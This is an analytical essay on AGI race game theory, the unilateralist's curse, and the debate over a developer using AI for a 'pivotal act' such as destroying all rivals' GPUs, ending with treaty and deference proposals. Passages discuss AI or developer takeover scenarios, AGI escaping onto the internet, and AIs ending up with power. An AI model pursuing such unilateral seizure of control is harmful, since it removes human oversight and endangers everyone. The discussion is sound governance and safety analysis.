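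Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. The OpenAI example fits less well than the others. According to Tan, Sam Altman argues that American-led AGI is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. That argument is mainly about who should control the technology, not whose system is safer.

Tan says the equation formalises the unilateralist's curse, and it does describe someone who acts alone, on a disputed estimate, partly for everyone's sake. But Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's actors compare acting with nobody acting, whereas Tan's saviour compares it with a more dangerous rival acting. Their curse also depends on random errors, which Tan's equation doesn't include. The saviour may be right that the rival is more dangerous, in which case deploying first reduces the danger the rival would have caused.

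In the original model, greater danger makes an initiative less likely to go ahead, but in the other it makes action more urgent for a saviour.

Adding errors to Tan's equation combines the two ideas. Suppose two systems are each 80 per cent safe and worth 5, which is too little for anyone to deploy them without a saviour premium. Each developer knows how safe its own system is but estimates the other's with an unbiased error whose standard deviation is 5 percentage points. If *D* is 100, a developer deploys when it thinks its rival's system is more than 6 points less safe than its own. The probability that at least one of them makes this mistake is 22 per cent. If *D* is 1,000, the threshold falls to just over half a point and the probability rises to 70 per cent.

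### When can restraint be stable?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, published by the research organisation RAND, two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The first country to develop AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. At equal speeds, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

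A country that accelerates alone raises its expected reward by

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

If this gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is smaller, neither has a reason to accelerate while the other holds back.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30 per cent, so that accelerating alone gains 16 before subtracting the cost *c*. Both countries expect 60 if they keep to the baseline. If *c* is 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 66, so restraint breaks down. If *c* is 30, it expects only 46 and does better to hold back. To deter a country from accelerating alone, the cost only needs to exceed the 16 it expects to gain, not the full difference of 80 between winning and losing.

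Mutual acceleration remains stable even when *c* is 30. Once one country accelerates, both incur *c* whatever the second country does, so the second gains 16 by accelerating too. This is Tan's cancellation effect, and the two models imply the same response to a rival that is certain to race. Abraham and colleagues add the possibility that neither country races, which makes the race a coordination problem in which both countries prefer mutual restraint but each needs assurance that the other will comply.

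They also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with a probability *p* that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when

*C* − *F* > ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*)

*C* is what a country earns per round from ordinary AI progress when both countries hold back, and *F* is what it earns by accelerating alone. When *c* is 10 and *p* is 90 per cent, *C* must exceed *F* by 0.67. If *p* falls to 50 per cent, the required gap rises to 6. Restraint may therefore become harder to maintain as AGI gets closer, although the countries could instead sustain it by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates.

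*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, calculates the risk at which restraint becomes stable. If winning is a gain of *W* and doom a loss of *L*, a lone developer gains nothing by building once the probability of doom exceeds *W* ÷ (*W* + *L*). The post's two-developer table sets both amounts at 100, so the threshold is 50 per cent. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and if 99 times, to 1 per cent. A commenter objected that the gain from winning might equal or exceed the loss from doom, because the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe. This is most plausible if value rises linearly with resources, so holding that view would make restraint harder to sustain.

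*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it comes.

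In the model, companies expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would affect companies whether they took part or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This resembles Tan's suicide region, but here companies enter it because the market is crowded, whereas in Tan's model two players are enough.

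Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, the extra resources can also allow more work on safety, but in a crowded market companies use them to race faster, which increases the danger.

The models differ mainly in what they allow the players to do. Tan's players can only lead or follow, RAND's can both hold back, and the companies studied by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can choose how much to spend on safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets each of two firms choose its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. In this model, greater danger favours slowing down, the reverse of Tan's result. But if the firms discount the future in a certain way, permanent racing can still be the only equilibrium, even though both are free to slow down.

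It also matters that the catastrophe is shared, because a large enough risk can deter a company when it falls on that company alone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which unsafe development moves a company forward one and a half times as fast but exposes only that company to a growing risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game of this kind in which two companies choose between always being safe and always being unsafe. If the maximum risk is below about 52 per cent, both choose to be unsafe. Between 52 and 92 per cent, either choice is stable if both make it, and above 92 per cent, only safety is stable.

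Finally, the models depend on how much the loser gets. If being first is worth less, a smaller danger is enough to make restraint worthwhile. Tan assumes the loser gets almost nothing, since the leader would dominate the follower militarily and economically. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers might benefit from the leader's work, possibly enough to give them the advantage. *Against racing to AGI*, a forum post, argues that racing isn't in anyone's self-interest, because international cooperation would bring most of the same benefits at much less risk.

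### Changing the payoffs

Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and proposes making the leader alone liable for deploying an unsafe system. If the liability is *P*, the first threshold rises to

(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *P*) ÷ *π*

when the winner takes everything. Setting *P* at twice *D* makes this equal to the planner's threshold. In the earlier example, a liability of 200 raises it from 12.5 to 62.5, and a liability of 50 raises it to 25.

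The full amount prevents launches that reduce the two players' combined welfare. Tan says it also eliminates the suicide region, but at a value of 62.5 the leader still expects to lose 20 after counting its liability, and the follower also expects to lose 20. Players could therefore still feel compelled to deploy at a private loss.

Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so developers would have to put up the money in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed without independent safety certification, whether or not the system turned out to be unsafe. This doesn't quite match the formula, in which the leader pays only if the system is unsafe. Because a developer that deployed without certification would be sure to lose the money, the amount could be smaller. A forfeit of 40 would have the same effect as a liability of 200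 with a 20 per cent chance of falling due.

Even so, no company or state could post collateral on the scale of a global catastrophe, as Tan concedes. Liability seems more useful for serious disasters that people would survive. Competition may already encourage some of the necessary safety spending, because customers want reliable products. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will produce considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident, but argues that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes.

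Prize-sharing works on the other side of the calculation. Under a "windfall clause", the winner would give others a share of its gains, which makes losing the race less frightening. Tan calculates the necessary share as

(1 − *π*) × *D* ÷ (*I* + 2 × (1 − *π*) × *D*)

In the example, this share is 40 per cent when *D* is 100 and 49 per cent when *D* is 1,000, and it approaches an equal split as *D* grows. At this share, all three thresholds are equal, so each player wants to deploy exactly when deployment benefits both.

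Since nobody knows *D* or *π* precisely, Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, arguing that the losses from delay are finite and recoverable. Bostrom's calculations about people who die while waiting for better medicine count against the claim that these losses are recoverable. Enforcement is a more basic difficulty. Tan's race is dangerous because the winner gains overwhelming power, and that power could also let the winner refuse to pay.

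Both remedies require verifying what developers are doing, as does restraint in the RAND model, where each country must know that the other is complying. Tan expects monitoring to reduce the pressure to race while it shows that a rival is years from deployment. Once it shows that the rival is close, the developer that is behind may rush out an unsafe system before it loses, much as teams in *Racing to the Precipice* take fewer precautions when they know a competitor is close behind. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing.

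Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, regulation of resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. If one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals have less reason to hurry, and all may be better off. UChicago Harris adds that this could explain why racing companies also ask for regulation, since common rules would reduce the pressure on each to sacrifice safety. Limiting computing power is less certain to help, because in a market with few companies it could leave less of it for safety research.

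*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that would arrange for laboratories to share computing power and data, and charge them a fee. Cooperation would speed up progress, so the fee would have to raise enough money to offset the added risk of catastrophe. The paper includes a proof that the scheme would eventually close the suicide region if sharing is worth much more to laboratories than the fee and direct deals between them remain expensive. The scheme would also have to start before capabilities advance too quickly, or a laboratory might deploy while the region was still open.

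## Should one developer carry out a pivotal act?

Liability, prize-sharing and verified restraint work only if rival developers accept them. A developer that controlled a powerful enough AI could carry out a pivotal act without anyone's consent, by using the AI to stop every other project. This would end both the race and the danger from careless rivals, but it would also be the largest gamble a developer could take alone.

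### What counts as pivotal

The term "pivotal act" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He defined it as an act that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. "Pivotal" originally also covered equally important catastrophes, which left researchers without a clear way to discuss winning moves. By late 2021 they had narrowed it to good events that "upset the current gameboard", either by settling the outcome in humanity's favour or by making a good outcome much more likely.

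Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing from a pack of cards in which black aces are fatal superintelligences and red aces are good ones. A card that raised the share of remaining aces that are red from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, but one that slowed the dealing by 1 per cent would not.

He calls this a guarded definition, meaning that he expects people to be tempted to stretch it and asks them not to. For example, someone seeking a grant to study unemployment among lorry drivers could claim that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step might be true, but the study would not reduce the main danger.

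A pivotal act doesn't have to involve force. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a limited AI builds a device that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies could do ten years of alignment work in about nine hours, so they would no longer be in a race with anybody, although they might still fail. But most of the debate is about a developer using its AI to shut down every other AGI project.

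The usual example of a pivotal act is destroying the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run AI. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) quotes Yudkowsky's claim that burning all GPUs would stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later, whereas using a language model to improve public debate would not. Yudkowsky later explained that he chose the phrase "to be frank about these things being scary". Others describe the example as a measure of how much power a pivotal act requires, not a working plan. Destroying existing chips would count as a pivotal act only if something also stopped factories from making more.

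Yudkowsky concludes that there are no weak pivotal acts. An AI that could prevent everyone else from building AGI would be too powerful for its limits to make it safe. Any group that attempted a pivotal act would therefore have to trust a system that could do enormous harm if the group had misjudged it.

Some researchers think the term "pivotal act" misleads people. One critic argued that it encourages heroic plans. In the critic's analogy, a team of firefighters might save an overheating nuclear reactor, but most of a power station's safety comes from many layers of protection that keep a failure from spreading. A defender of the term replied that AGI would destroy the world by default, and that gradual improvement is unlikely to prevent this without some decisive event. The defender added that concrete plans look less hopeful than vague ones mainly because their difficulties are easier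 to see.

### The argument for acting alone

The case for a forcible shutdown has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI that isn't aligned with human values could kill everyone.
2. If other projects keep running, one of them will eventually build such a system.
3. Governments won't stop them in time.
4. The first group with an AGI it can control should therefore use it to stop the rest.

Andrew Critch, a co-author of ARCHES, published the best-known criticism of this argument in 2022. He had heard the argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of them serious, though he didn't think leading laboratories held the view. He accepts the first two premises. The version he criticises leaves out the third, and he points out that the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because the world could stop careless projects in some other way. Most of his opponents responded by defending the third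 premise.

The conclusion also assumes that the group is right to think it can control its AGI.

The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* gives a reason to expect someone to attempt a pivotal act, whether or not it is wise. It argues that if nobody acts, many groups will eventually have AGIs that can rapidly improve themselves, and whoever attacks first will probably win. The post predicts that the first groups to control an AGI will foresee this and attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. It adds that people who run AGI projects tend to like power and prefer their own values to other people's. If that is right, those who attempt a real pivotal act would have less pure motives than the altruists in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's model.

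### Harm from the intention alone

Critch's main objection is that a laboratory would have to prepare for years before it could act, and the preparation would do harm even if the act never took place. He has in mind laboratories that plan to hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, turn the public against those competitors with automated media campaigns, or threaten to do any of these things.

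A laboratory with such a plan needs employees who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would stop trusting it and refuse to work with it. As it grew, its members would also begin to suspect one another of not supporting the plan. In his second post, Critch adds that a chief executive would have reason to fear such employees, because people willing to violate other companies' property for the greater good might also leave with a thumb drive and deploy the AGI according to their own idea of the greater good.

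Rivals would learn of the plan too, if only because staff change jobs. They would fear for their equipment and perhaps their lives, and hurry to build AGI first. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, the plan would increase enmity between the teams, and so reduce the precautions each one takes. The laboratory would also feel pressure to use its AGI before competitors could shut it down or defend themselves, which would make a rash decision more likely.

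Critch thinks a laboratory will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. Instead of carrying out a pivotal act, it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted that such capabilities were possible or worrying, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

He thinks humanity should be able to shut down AI by destroying hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible nation is building one unsafely. He suggests non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. But he argues that AGI laboratories should not plan to build this capability themselves.

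In the second post, Critch builds on this by distinguishing a pivotal act from a pivotal process. He imagines an "AI immune system", consisting of a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of it, and a pivotal process with the same result if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it. He argues that a pivotal process is safer, because the change can happen piece by piece, and more practical, because nobody has to fear that one group is about to transform the world. He doesn't claim that humanity will manage the necessary coordination.

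A process also protects against the unilateralist's curse. If the system works only when many institutions contribute, one institution that overrates it can't complete it alone. However, an institution that underrates the system may be able to block it.

### Would governments act in time?

The most pointed reply to Critch concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous or transmissible in order to study it. One commenter observed that governments had not banned this research, despite having plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations. The commenter argued that such a ban should be easier than one on AI, since people know what a plague looks like and there is no huge economic incentive to create one, and so questioned why demonstrations of AI would lead governments to act together.

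The same commenter later partly conceded the point. They thought governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on AI capabilities in the year after Critch's post, though there was still no ban and none seemed likely.

Yudkowsky more bluntly called a shutdown capability held by humanity "obviously impossible in real life" and suggested that Critch first get gain-of-function research banned, which should be much easier. Critch answered that he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet if he were betting from outside the universe, but that giving up on mainstream institutions wasn't productive.

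The commenter who raised gain-of-function research also argued that acting alone is far easier than getting the major governments to act together. Critch objected that this ignores the harm done by the intentions leading up to the act. The commenter replied that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing it with government action, and that a group aiming to act alone is orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for how rivals would react.

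Neither of them put numbers on the comparison, and the result depends on whether one starts from today or from the point when a group already controls an AGI. Suppose that a group with a controllable AGI would have a 20 per cent chance of carrying out a pivotal act successfully, and that governments have a 2 per cent chance of jointly stopping dangerous projects. Acting alone then looks ten times better. But if a group that adopts the plan today has only a 10 per cent chance of being the first to control an AGI, its overall chance is also 2 per cent. Any increase in racing that the plan causes would also count against it.

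Another commenter doubted that the intention to carry out a pivotal act would make much difference to racing, because developers already have many reasons to race. Others looked for a compromise. One suggested that a group should build a safe AGI, try to persuade governments to halt other projects, and keep a unilateral shutdown in reserve. The same commenter acknowledged that the group would still decide for itself when persuasion had failed, and might do so very early. Another proposed that developers agree in advance to stop work if the first to succeed asks them to, in exchange for good treatment. A shutdown would then require force only against those who had refused to sign.

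Yudkowsky raised a different objection to Critch's pivotal process in a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He argued that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning all GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Another commenter asked what a system based in the United States would do if it detected a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia, and how often it would fire by mistake.

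Under the proposal, many institutions might share the decision to build the system, but a single operator could still decide when to use it. The unilateralist's curse would then apply to that decision, unless firing the emitters also required agreement.

### After the shutdown

One of Critch's commenters asked what a developer would do the day after its AI destroyed every rival's chips. The commenter argued that every government would regard the developer as an enemy and try to destroy it. If the developer couldn't defend itself, governments would rebuild the chip factories and carry on, in a more hostile world than before. The AI would therefore have to be able to defeat every country's armed forces. To prevent society from collapsing, the developer would then have to govern, or persuade existing governments to follow its plans. The commenter concluded that any true pivotal act would require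 the developer to become a world government.

A defender of pivotal acts suggested ways around this, without claiming they were realistic. An AI might win people over with propaganda, or release tiny machines that destroy GPUs, do little else and are very hard to eradicate. The critic thought people would design chips that the machines didn't recognise as GPUs, and considered mass propaganda another way of taking power.

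If the critic is right, the plan loses much of its appeal. Its supporters hope that a developer could choose a narrow task that is just enough to end the danger, and so avoid having to align an AI in every respect. In a forum exchange about MIRI's plans, one commenter advised frontier laboratories to aim for whichever sufficient act was easiest to align an AI for. But an AI that can defeat armies and help govern the world isn't narrow, and it might be almost as hard to align as one people could trust with everything.

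The objection applies less to the fifty fast-thinking researchers, who wouldn't need to conquer anybody. But an AI that could copy human brains accurately would itself have to be very capable, and the researchers would still need to turn their results into lasting safety.

A shutdown alone also only delays AGI. A six-year delay is pivotal only if people can use those years to reach a good outcome. If the delay has no fixed limit, somebody must decide when it ends and what kind of AI to build then. A developer that has made itself the world's ruler would make those decisions too, and nobody could correct its errors.

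### The most confident group acts

The blogger Scott Alexander defended a more modest position in reply to Critch. He agreed that founding a company to carry out a pivotal act might be a bad idea. But he favoured a norm that well-meaning people who happen to have an AI capable of a pivotal act should carry it out, since bad people will do so whatever the norm is. He thought good people would not need to race one another, because each would be happy for any of the others to act. He recognised that a group might act without being sure its AI was aligned, but regarded this as a matter for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased in that analysis.

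The unilateralist's curse is such a reason, and it applies even if no team is biased. Suppose that five well-meaning groups each have an AGI, and that a pivotal act is worthwhile only if the AGI is at least 80 per cent likely to do as intended. The true figure for each AGI is 70 per cent. If the groups' estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one group will go ahead. Those that do will, on average, put the likelihood that their AGI does as intended at about 85 per cent. If good people follow a norm of acting when their own analysis favours it, those who act will therefore tend to be the most overconfident.

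The example may exaggerate the number of groups. Only a developer with a large lead could carry out such an act, so there may be only one candidate at a time. A single group would go ahead wrongly 16 per cent of the time. But a leader that holds back may soon lose its lead, and the choice then passes to the next group. If five groups each get a turn, the chance that at least one of them acts is again 58 per cent. The leader may also have got ahead partly by spending less time on checks, as the race models predict, and its estimate would then probably be worse than average.

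A group that followed the advice to look for the act that is easiest to align an AI to perform would also be exposed to the optimizer's curse. The candidate that looks easiest is likely to be one whose difficulty the group has underestimated.

A lone leader also has less opportunity to correct itself. In the earlier cases, an actor could count it as evidence against an initiative when others who could have acted chose not to. A leader whose rivals have no comparable AI learns nothing from their inaction, because they couldn't have acted. It would have to show its evidence to outsiders and ask for their judgement, which is close to what Critch recommends, but secrecy and fear of sabotage would discourage the leader from doing so.

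### When the default looks hopeless

Someone could accept all this and still favour a pivotal act, on the grounds that a bad gamble is better than certain disaster. A participant in a forum discussion about whether individuals or committees should control AI developers made a general version of this argument. They argued that individual control makes developers' policies more varied, which is bad if events are going well but at least provides a chance of avoiding disaster if disaster is the likely default.

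Another participant replied that one reckless developer can do more harm than one careful developer can prevent, because a single developer can push the frontier forward but can't make everyone pause. If each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of being reckless enough to cause a catastrophe, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them will be. More variety among developers helps only if an unusually good one can rescue everyone, which is what a pivotal act is supposed to make possible.

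Let *p* be the chance of a good outcome if the developer acts, and *q* the chance of one if it doesn't. If all good outcomes are equally valuable and all failures equally bad, acting is better whenever

*p* > *q*

If *q* is zero, the argument from a hopeless default is valid, because any chance of success is enough to justify acting. But small changes in *q* can reverse the decision. A developer that gives its plan a 10 per cent chance of success should act if it puts *q* at 1 per cent and hold back if it puts *q* at 20 per cent.

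Like *p*, *q* has to be estimated. It depends on whether other AIs will be misaligned, whether governments will respond, and whether rivals will become more careful. Suppose the true values are 30 per cent for *p* and 40 per cent for *q*, so acting is a mistake. The table shows how often five developers go wrong, assuming every error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| What the developers misjudge | One developer acts | At least one of five acts | A majority favours acting |
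|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own plan (*p*) | 16% | 58% | 3% |
| Both, with independent errors | 24% | 75% | 9% |
| Both, with the same error about the default (*q*) | 24% | 55% | 19% |

Uncertainty about the default therefore makes the curse worse. When all the errors are independent, a developer that wrongly acts believes, on average, that its plan has a 39 per cent chance of going well and the default a 31 per cent chance, which is roughly the reverse of the truth. Its mistake comes equally from overestimating its own plan and underestimating the default.

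The last row is probably the most realistic, because people who take pivotal acts seriously tend to have read the same arguments for despair. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

The despair is open to dispute. MIRI's *The Problem* states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. A review on the legal and security site Lawfare calls the central thesis of Yudkowsky's latest book unproven, because it depends on several open questions. Even if MIRI is right about what such a system would do, *q* also includes the chance that people will decide not to build one. The commenter who had cited gain-of-function research became slightly more hopeful about this within a year or so. In autumn 2026, MIRI's blog reported that AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible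 slowdown. These changes show that a developer that treated *q* as zero in 2022 would have been justifying an irreversible act with a judgement that was open to change, though they don't show that *q* is high.

Waiting therefore has some value, since it lets a developer learn more about both *p* and *q*. But the developer may also lose its lead, and one that has already decided the default is hopeless will give that risk the most weight.

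The argument also assumes that failure can be no worse than the default. If both mean extinction, a failed act only brings it sooner. But a partly successful act might leave a permanent tyranny, or an AI that keeps people alive in misery. Suppose a good outcome is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and any failure leads to an outcome of this kind, worth −50. Even if extinction is otherwise certain, the act is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above one in three.

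A developer with linear values might also call the default outcome hopeless merely because other people would shape the future, but that is a judgement about how good the future would be, not about whether humanity would survive.

### What MIRI advocates now

Yudkowsky introduced the term "pivotal act", but he and MIRI now recommend a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development rather than a pivotal act by a laboratory. MIRI was founded in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It soon gave up that assumption, and until about 2022 it mainly did technical research on how to build such an AI without catastrophe. In 2024, it announced that its new objective was to convince the major powers to carry out the shutdown. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a wider public in their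 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The argument for a pivotal act assumes that a group has an AGI it can control, but MIRI thinks nobody using present methods will have one. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, Yudkowsky grants that well-meaning teams may be marginally less dangerous but thinks the outcome would be the same.

MIRI applies similar reasoning to governments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 report by its technical governance team, compares four courses the world could take. In one, the United States races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere, the nearest equivalent to a pivotal act by a state. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the report rejects this as too dangerous because other powers might respond with sabotage or war, and even if the United States won, the AIs would end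 up with the power. MIRI also rejects leaving decisions mostly to companies and relying on a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects.

It accepts only the fourth course, which it calls "Off Switch and Halt". Countries would first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, then probably use them to impose a long halt. MIRI argues that people who disagree about the need for a halt can still agree to build the off switch. The off switch resembles the shutdown capability Critch wanted humanity to have, but it relies mainly on monitoring chips rather than destroying them.

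MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft international agreement, first published in November 2025, describes how this might work. The United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. The agreement would set limits on training according to the number of basic arithmetic operations it uses:

- Inspectors would monitor any training that used more than 10^22 operations.
- Further training of an existing model could not use more than 10^23.
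- No training at all could use more than 10^24.

For comparison, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The agreement would also restrict research that made powerful AI cheaper to train. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth roughly $500,000 in 2025) into a monitored facility. Narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

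Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe that the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist. MIRI therefore proposes reaching an agreement in stages, beginning with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It suggests that a near miss or a surge of public support could change the politics quickly. MIRI's plan thus depends on the kind of government action that Critch's opponents dismissed in 2022, though MIRI doesn't claim that such action is likely.

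In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky likewise favours a global treaty on AI hardware over action by individuals or companies. He rejects violence outside the law, partly because shutting down one company or data centre wouldn't change the course of events. That reason wouldn't apply to an act that stopped every project, but his doubts about controlling the AI would.

The treaty would still rest on force. If other measures failed, the draft would let a signatory launch limited cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. MIRI would require the state to have credible evidence, to have exhausted the alternatives or face an emergency, to give its reasons publicly and to minimise other harm. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* questioned whether force is more legitimate simply because a state uses it, and pointed out that the English Parliament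 fought Charles I in defence of norms the king was violating.

The draft also leaves some room for the unilateralist's curse. Its executive council, initially just the United States and China, would decide unanimously, so neither could relax the rules alone. But the council seems to review an attack after it happens, so in an emergency, a government that wrongly believed a rival was close to superintelligence could strike before having to defend its evidence.

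## Which rules of deference would correct the bias, and what do they cost?

Under MIRI's draft treaty, neither the United States nor China could relax the limits on AI without the other's consent. This would prevent one overconfident government from relaxing them too soon, but an overcautious one could keep them in place too long. Every rule that restrains unilateral action risks this second error, so a useful rule has to stop harmful initiatives without stopping many good ones.

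### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for anyone in a unilateralist situation who acts out of concern for the common good: "reduce your likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative". The reduction should be as large as "ex ante would be expected to lift the curse", with *ex ante* meaning judged in advance. A policy lifts the curse if, when everyone in unilateralist situations follows it, people's ability to act or block alone should no longer be expected to produce too many or too few initiatives.

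The principle therefore allows people to act alone, but under it they should be slower both to act and to block action. It is meant to remove a group's bias, not all its errors. If one member decides for everybody, that person will sometimes be wrong but is equally likely to err in either direction, so the curse no longer applies.

People can correct their own estimates by requiring stronger evidence when others could also act, but most won't manage the calculation this takes. They can also pool their information before deciding, or base the decision on something other than their own estimates.

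### Pooling information

Averaging the estimates of five actors with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.45. An initiative worth −1 then looks worthwhile 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for one actor judging alone.

Bostrom and colleagues expect pooling to fail in some cases. Communication takes time, the actors may not know who else could take the same step, and sharing dangerous information may amount to publishing it. People also often still disagree after a full briefing and long discussion.

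AI developers might be able to pool their judgements without disclosing their evidence. *Making Consensus Tractable* (2010) models a committee whose members each interview a job candidate in private and then vote publicly, round after round, on whether to hire. Each member sees only the others' votes. Someone who keeps voting to hire after several colleagues have voted against probably has strong evidence, which may change their colleagues' minds. The committee eventually agrees. AI developers could in principle vote like this on whether a model is safe to release, without showing one another their tests. But the model assumes ideal Bayesian reasoners, who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. An efficient algorithm can do their calculations, but people reasoning without it would at best approximate them.

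### Rules that bind action but not belief

Actors who still disagree can let a rule decide what they do. Bostrom and colleagues call this moral deference and sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Someone who thinks an initiative is worth +0.5 can keep thinking and saying so, but doesn't carry it out if the rule forbids it.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives as its simplest example a rule that the tallest person able to take the initiative decides whether to take it, and everyone else defers. This lifts the curse because height is unrelated to how optimistic someone is about the initiative. But the group has no protection if the tallest member is biased or mistaken, and people are unlikely to accept the rule.

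Another rule is to defer to existing institutions, including law and custom, if the curse would disappear once everyone did. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice. The agreement had no legal force but may have helped. Armstrong says institutions built for other purposes can also help. He thinks a single city is very unlikely to start cooling the planet over the world's objections, because countries have learned to negotiate about such things, and negotiators share information and estimates.

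This rule works only as well as the institutions available. Armstrong's example of a failure is leaded petrol, which companies introduced in the 1920s, when governments had little ability to detect and regulate pollution. National laws can also recreate the problem between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of an initiative is the most likely to permit it. Bostrom and colleagues added a warning in the 2016 version of their paper that an institution may also be biased.

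**An actual vote.** Where no suitable institution exists, people can create a procedure for deciding together. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed by consensus on guidelines for resuming. Bostrom and colleagues also propose a majority vote among those able to undertake the initiative, in which each person would promote the vote, obey the result and encourage the others to obey it.

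If the actors can't communicate, each can imagine a vote among them and act only if it expects a majority to favour acting. When everyone predicts correctly, this works as well as a real vote. But an actor with a favourable estimate will tend to assume that others have reached similar estimates, and so expect a majority in favour. The rule helps only if optimistic actors realise that they are unusually optimistic.

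Even small prediction errors bring back much of the curse. Suppose each of five actors predicts the majority correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes. At least one of them will then go ahead with an initiative worth −1 about 43 per cent of the time, because one wrong prediction is enough. If each is right 98 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 12 per cent.

One justification for obeying a vote one believes is wrong comes from rule consequentialism, the view that an action is right if it follows the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. Another treats deference as a practical guide. In the 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues compare it with the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of legal authority, which holds that you should normally obey an authority if doing so helps you act on your existing reasons better than relying on your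 own judgement would.

### Comparing the rules

The table shows the results of the rules for five actors whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. It also includes two intermediate rules, one requiring two of the five actors to agree and the other requiring four. The last column gives the average result per initiative if half of the initiatives are worth +1 and half are worth −1. Actors who always judged correctly would gain an average of 0.50 per initiative.

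| Who must favour the initiative | It goes ahead when worth −1 | It doesn't go ahead when worth +1 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one actor | 58% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| Any two | 18% | 0.3% | 0.41 |
| One designated decider | 16% | 16% | 0.34 |
| A majority | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.47 |
| The average of all five estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.49 |
| Any four | 0.3% | 18% | 0.41 |
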